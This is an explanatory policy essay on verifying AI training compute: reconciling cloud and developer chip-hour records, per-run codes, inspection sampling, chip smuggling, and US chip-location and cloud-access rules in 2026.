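Comparing import and export records already works, roughly, for chips. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but the figures are totals and don't link the two countries' records of individual shipments. Some of the servers may have travelled through a third country, so that Malaysia recorded a different destination.

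The comparison with nuclear material fails when inspectors turn from the chips themselves to how they were used. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium months after it was produced, but a chip that trained a model for three months looks the same as one that stood idle, so any evidence of its use has to come from a record made at the time. A finished model also differs from enriched uranium in that a developer can copy it without using up any material, and the copy may fit on a few disks.

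Inspectors can use chip time as a partial substitute for weight. A thousand chips have exactly 24,000 chip-hours in a day, and the developer must have used each one for training or other work, or left it idle. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a register of these activities. Inspectors would verify it piece by piece until too few unverified hours remained for a forbidden training run.

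### Balancing one developer's books

Suppose that a developer rents all its chips from one cloud company. For January to March, the company reports 50 million chip-hours and the developer declares 44 million. An inspector accepts an explanation for the gap only if a second record supports it:

| Item | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Cloud company's report | 50.0 |
| Developer: one large training run | 30.0 |
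| Developer: experiments | 6.0 |
| Developer: answering customers' questions | 8.0 |
| **Gap between the reports** | **6.0** |
| Chips under repair, listed in the cloud company's fault log | 2.5 |
| Work in late March that appears in the developer's April figures | 1.0 |
| Hours passed on to a partner, which confirms them | 0.5 |
| **Unexplained** | **2.0** |

The unexplained hours are only 4 percent of the total, but they could hide a large model. If each chip can do 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, like those at Colossus 2, and utilisation is 35 percent, they amount to:

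(2.0 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (5 × 10^15) × 0.35 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so two reports could agree on 96 percent of a developer's chip-hours and still miss a model that the developer should have reported.

The remainder does not prove that such a model exists. A gap of 2 million would be unremarkable if each side's count could be wrong by 5 percent, but would need an explanation if the counts were accurate to within 1 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the site and impose stricter monitoring, and only later demand a pause or impose penalties.

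### A key for each training run

The reports in this example could not show which model used the hours. The European threshold applies to individual models, so totals can agree even when a developer has misreported the one that matters. With the same chips and utilisation, a run reaches the threshold after about 1.6 million chip-hours:

| Training run | Developer's figure (million chip-hours) | Cloud company's figure (million chip-hours) |
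|---|---|---|
| Run 7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Run 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **2.2** | **2.2** |

The developer has moved 400,000 hours from Run 7 to Run 8, which keeps both below the threshold. Only a code that appears in both files would reveal this.

The files also need to identify the site and the period in the same way. If Run 7 used a million chip-hours from each of two cloud companies, neither company's records would show that it had passed the threshold. An inspector could add the two figures only if both companies had recorded the same code for the run. Without start and end times, the inspector could not tell whether a site's figures for March and for the first quarter described the same hours.

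A model's name would make a poor key, because developers often choose the name after training. A regulator could issue a code before the run begins. The developer would attach the code to every job sent to the data centre, and the cloud company would store it with the computing hours used. If the run started from an earlier model, the new entry would also give that model's code. Inspectors need that link in California, where later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations.

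The cloud company would measure the hours, but the developer would still supply the label. A developer could stop a run shortly before the threshold, continue it under a new code and report two small runs. In record linkage terms, this is a deliberate missed match. Shavit would prevent it by requiring every new run to start from random weights that a known formula generates from a short seed. An inspector could then rerun the formula to check whether the "new" run had started from scratch. Legitimate fine-tuning would need an exception, which is one reason to record the earlier model's code.

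Shavit also suggests that chips store a hash of the settings and training data before a training run starts. That hash could serve as part of the key, since a developer could not easily change the plan afterwards to match a false account. The method works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data is generated during training.

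### Developers without a supplier

Many developers own some or all of their data centres, so no outside cloud company has records to check the compute they report using there. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, and Google designs its own chips and owns the data centres that hold them. These developers resemble self-employed people in Denmark, whose earnings no employer reports to the tax authority.

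Outside companies still hold some relevant records. A chip factory can report how many chips it delivered, and a utility can report how much electricity a site used. Neither record identifies a training run, so inspectors would need logs from the chips or regular access to the site. Record linkage is therefore weakest for some of the companies with the most compute.

A second reporter also provides no check if it agrees to lie. A cloud company may have a motive to do so if it depends on one developer for much of its income or owns shares in it. But false reports of hours used would be hard to keep up, because the company's bills also have to match its revenue and bank statements. Collusion is more dangerous when organised by a government, which could order several companies to contribute a few chips each to a secret run, so that an inspection of any one company would probably find nothing.

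Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock and inspecting a random sample. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The calculation dates from 2023, and the number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the world's computing capacity.

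Conspiracies also become riskier as more people learn of them. If 20 people knew about a hidden run and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 18 percent. With 200 people, it would be about 87 percent. But employees who fear the same government do not decide independently, so the real chance could be much lower.

### Chips outside the register

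A register that starts now will miss chips that have already been smuggled. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, the equivalent of one or two of the largest AI supercomputers in early 2026. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors openly selling restricted H100s at a market in Shenzhen.

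These chips will matter less as newer ones replace them, but they could support large training runs in the meantime. Location checks could help find newly smuggled chips, since inspectors could follow up on any chip that never responds. But most of the chips they follow up on might not have been smuggled. Suppose a register lists a million chips, of which 2,000 have been smuggled and 10,000 are broken or switched off. If none of these 12,000 respond, only one in six of them has been smuggled, and most inspections will find chips that are broken or switched off.

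### Trade secrets and more efficient training

Developers have reason to fear that inspectors will leak their data, methods and models. Shavit would at first give inspectors only hashes of this material. The originals would later go into a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides had examined and that had no outside connection. The cluster would repeat parts of the training and report only whether the developer had passed. No such cluster exists yet for large models, and it would be difficult to build one that rival governments both trust.

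Simple counts of chips and hours are less sensitive, but a developer's hours on each run would still show its competitors what it was planning. The body collecting the data could publish only totals. Developers would probably report more openly if that body were separate from the regulator that imposes fines. In the nuclear system, the IAEA similarly reports violations but leaves the response to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council.

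If better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with half the compute, a limit of 10^25 FLOP no longer restricts the same abilities. Regulators can halve the limit to compensate, but finding the smaller runs takes about twice as many inspections. Baker and colleagues see verification's role as monitoring the most advanced models long enough for others to prepare defences, and do not think it can keep a given ability out of reach forever.

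Even if efficiency gains make compute a weaker guide to what a model can do, they do not make a compute record less accurate. An inspector could still establish whether a developer had used the 9 × 10^24 FLOP it declared.

### Chip-location and cloud law in late 2026

The main US proposal for verifying the location of chips is the Chip Security Act. The text Huizenga's office published in May 2025, *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification. A House committee approved a looser version in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that version gives the department up to a year and lets it choose among several methods. In November, Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act, with a final text expected in December.

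Whether the law creates an independent record will depend on the method chosen. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, location signals and company attestations as the options, but an attestation would be another self-report. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also rightly objects that a company can move chips before the bill's "periodic" inspections unless these are random or come at very short notice.

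The industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could do it. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions.

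A new BIS rule on cloud computing took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

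The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, that many chips would need about fifteen months to perform 10^25 FLOP. Data centres that share work over a network count together, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between sites.

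Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. To comply, cloud companies will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers and how much computing power each group of them can use. This is part of the information an independent record would need. But the rule controls access to chips and does not require regular reports of the hours each customer spent on each training run. It also does not cover an American developer renting chips in the United States.
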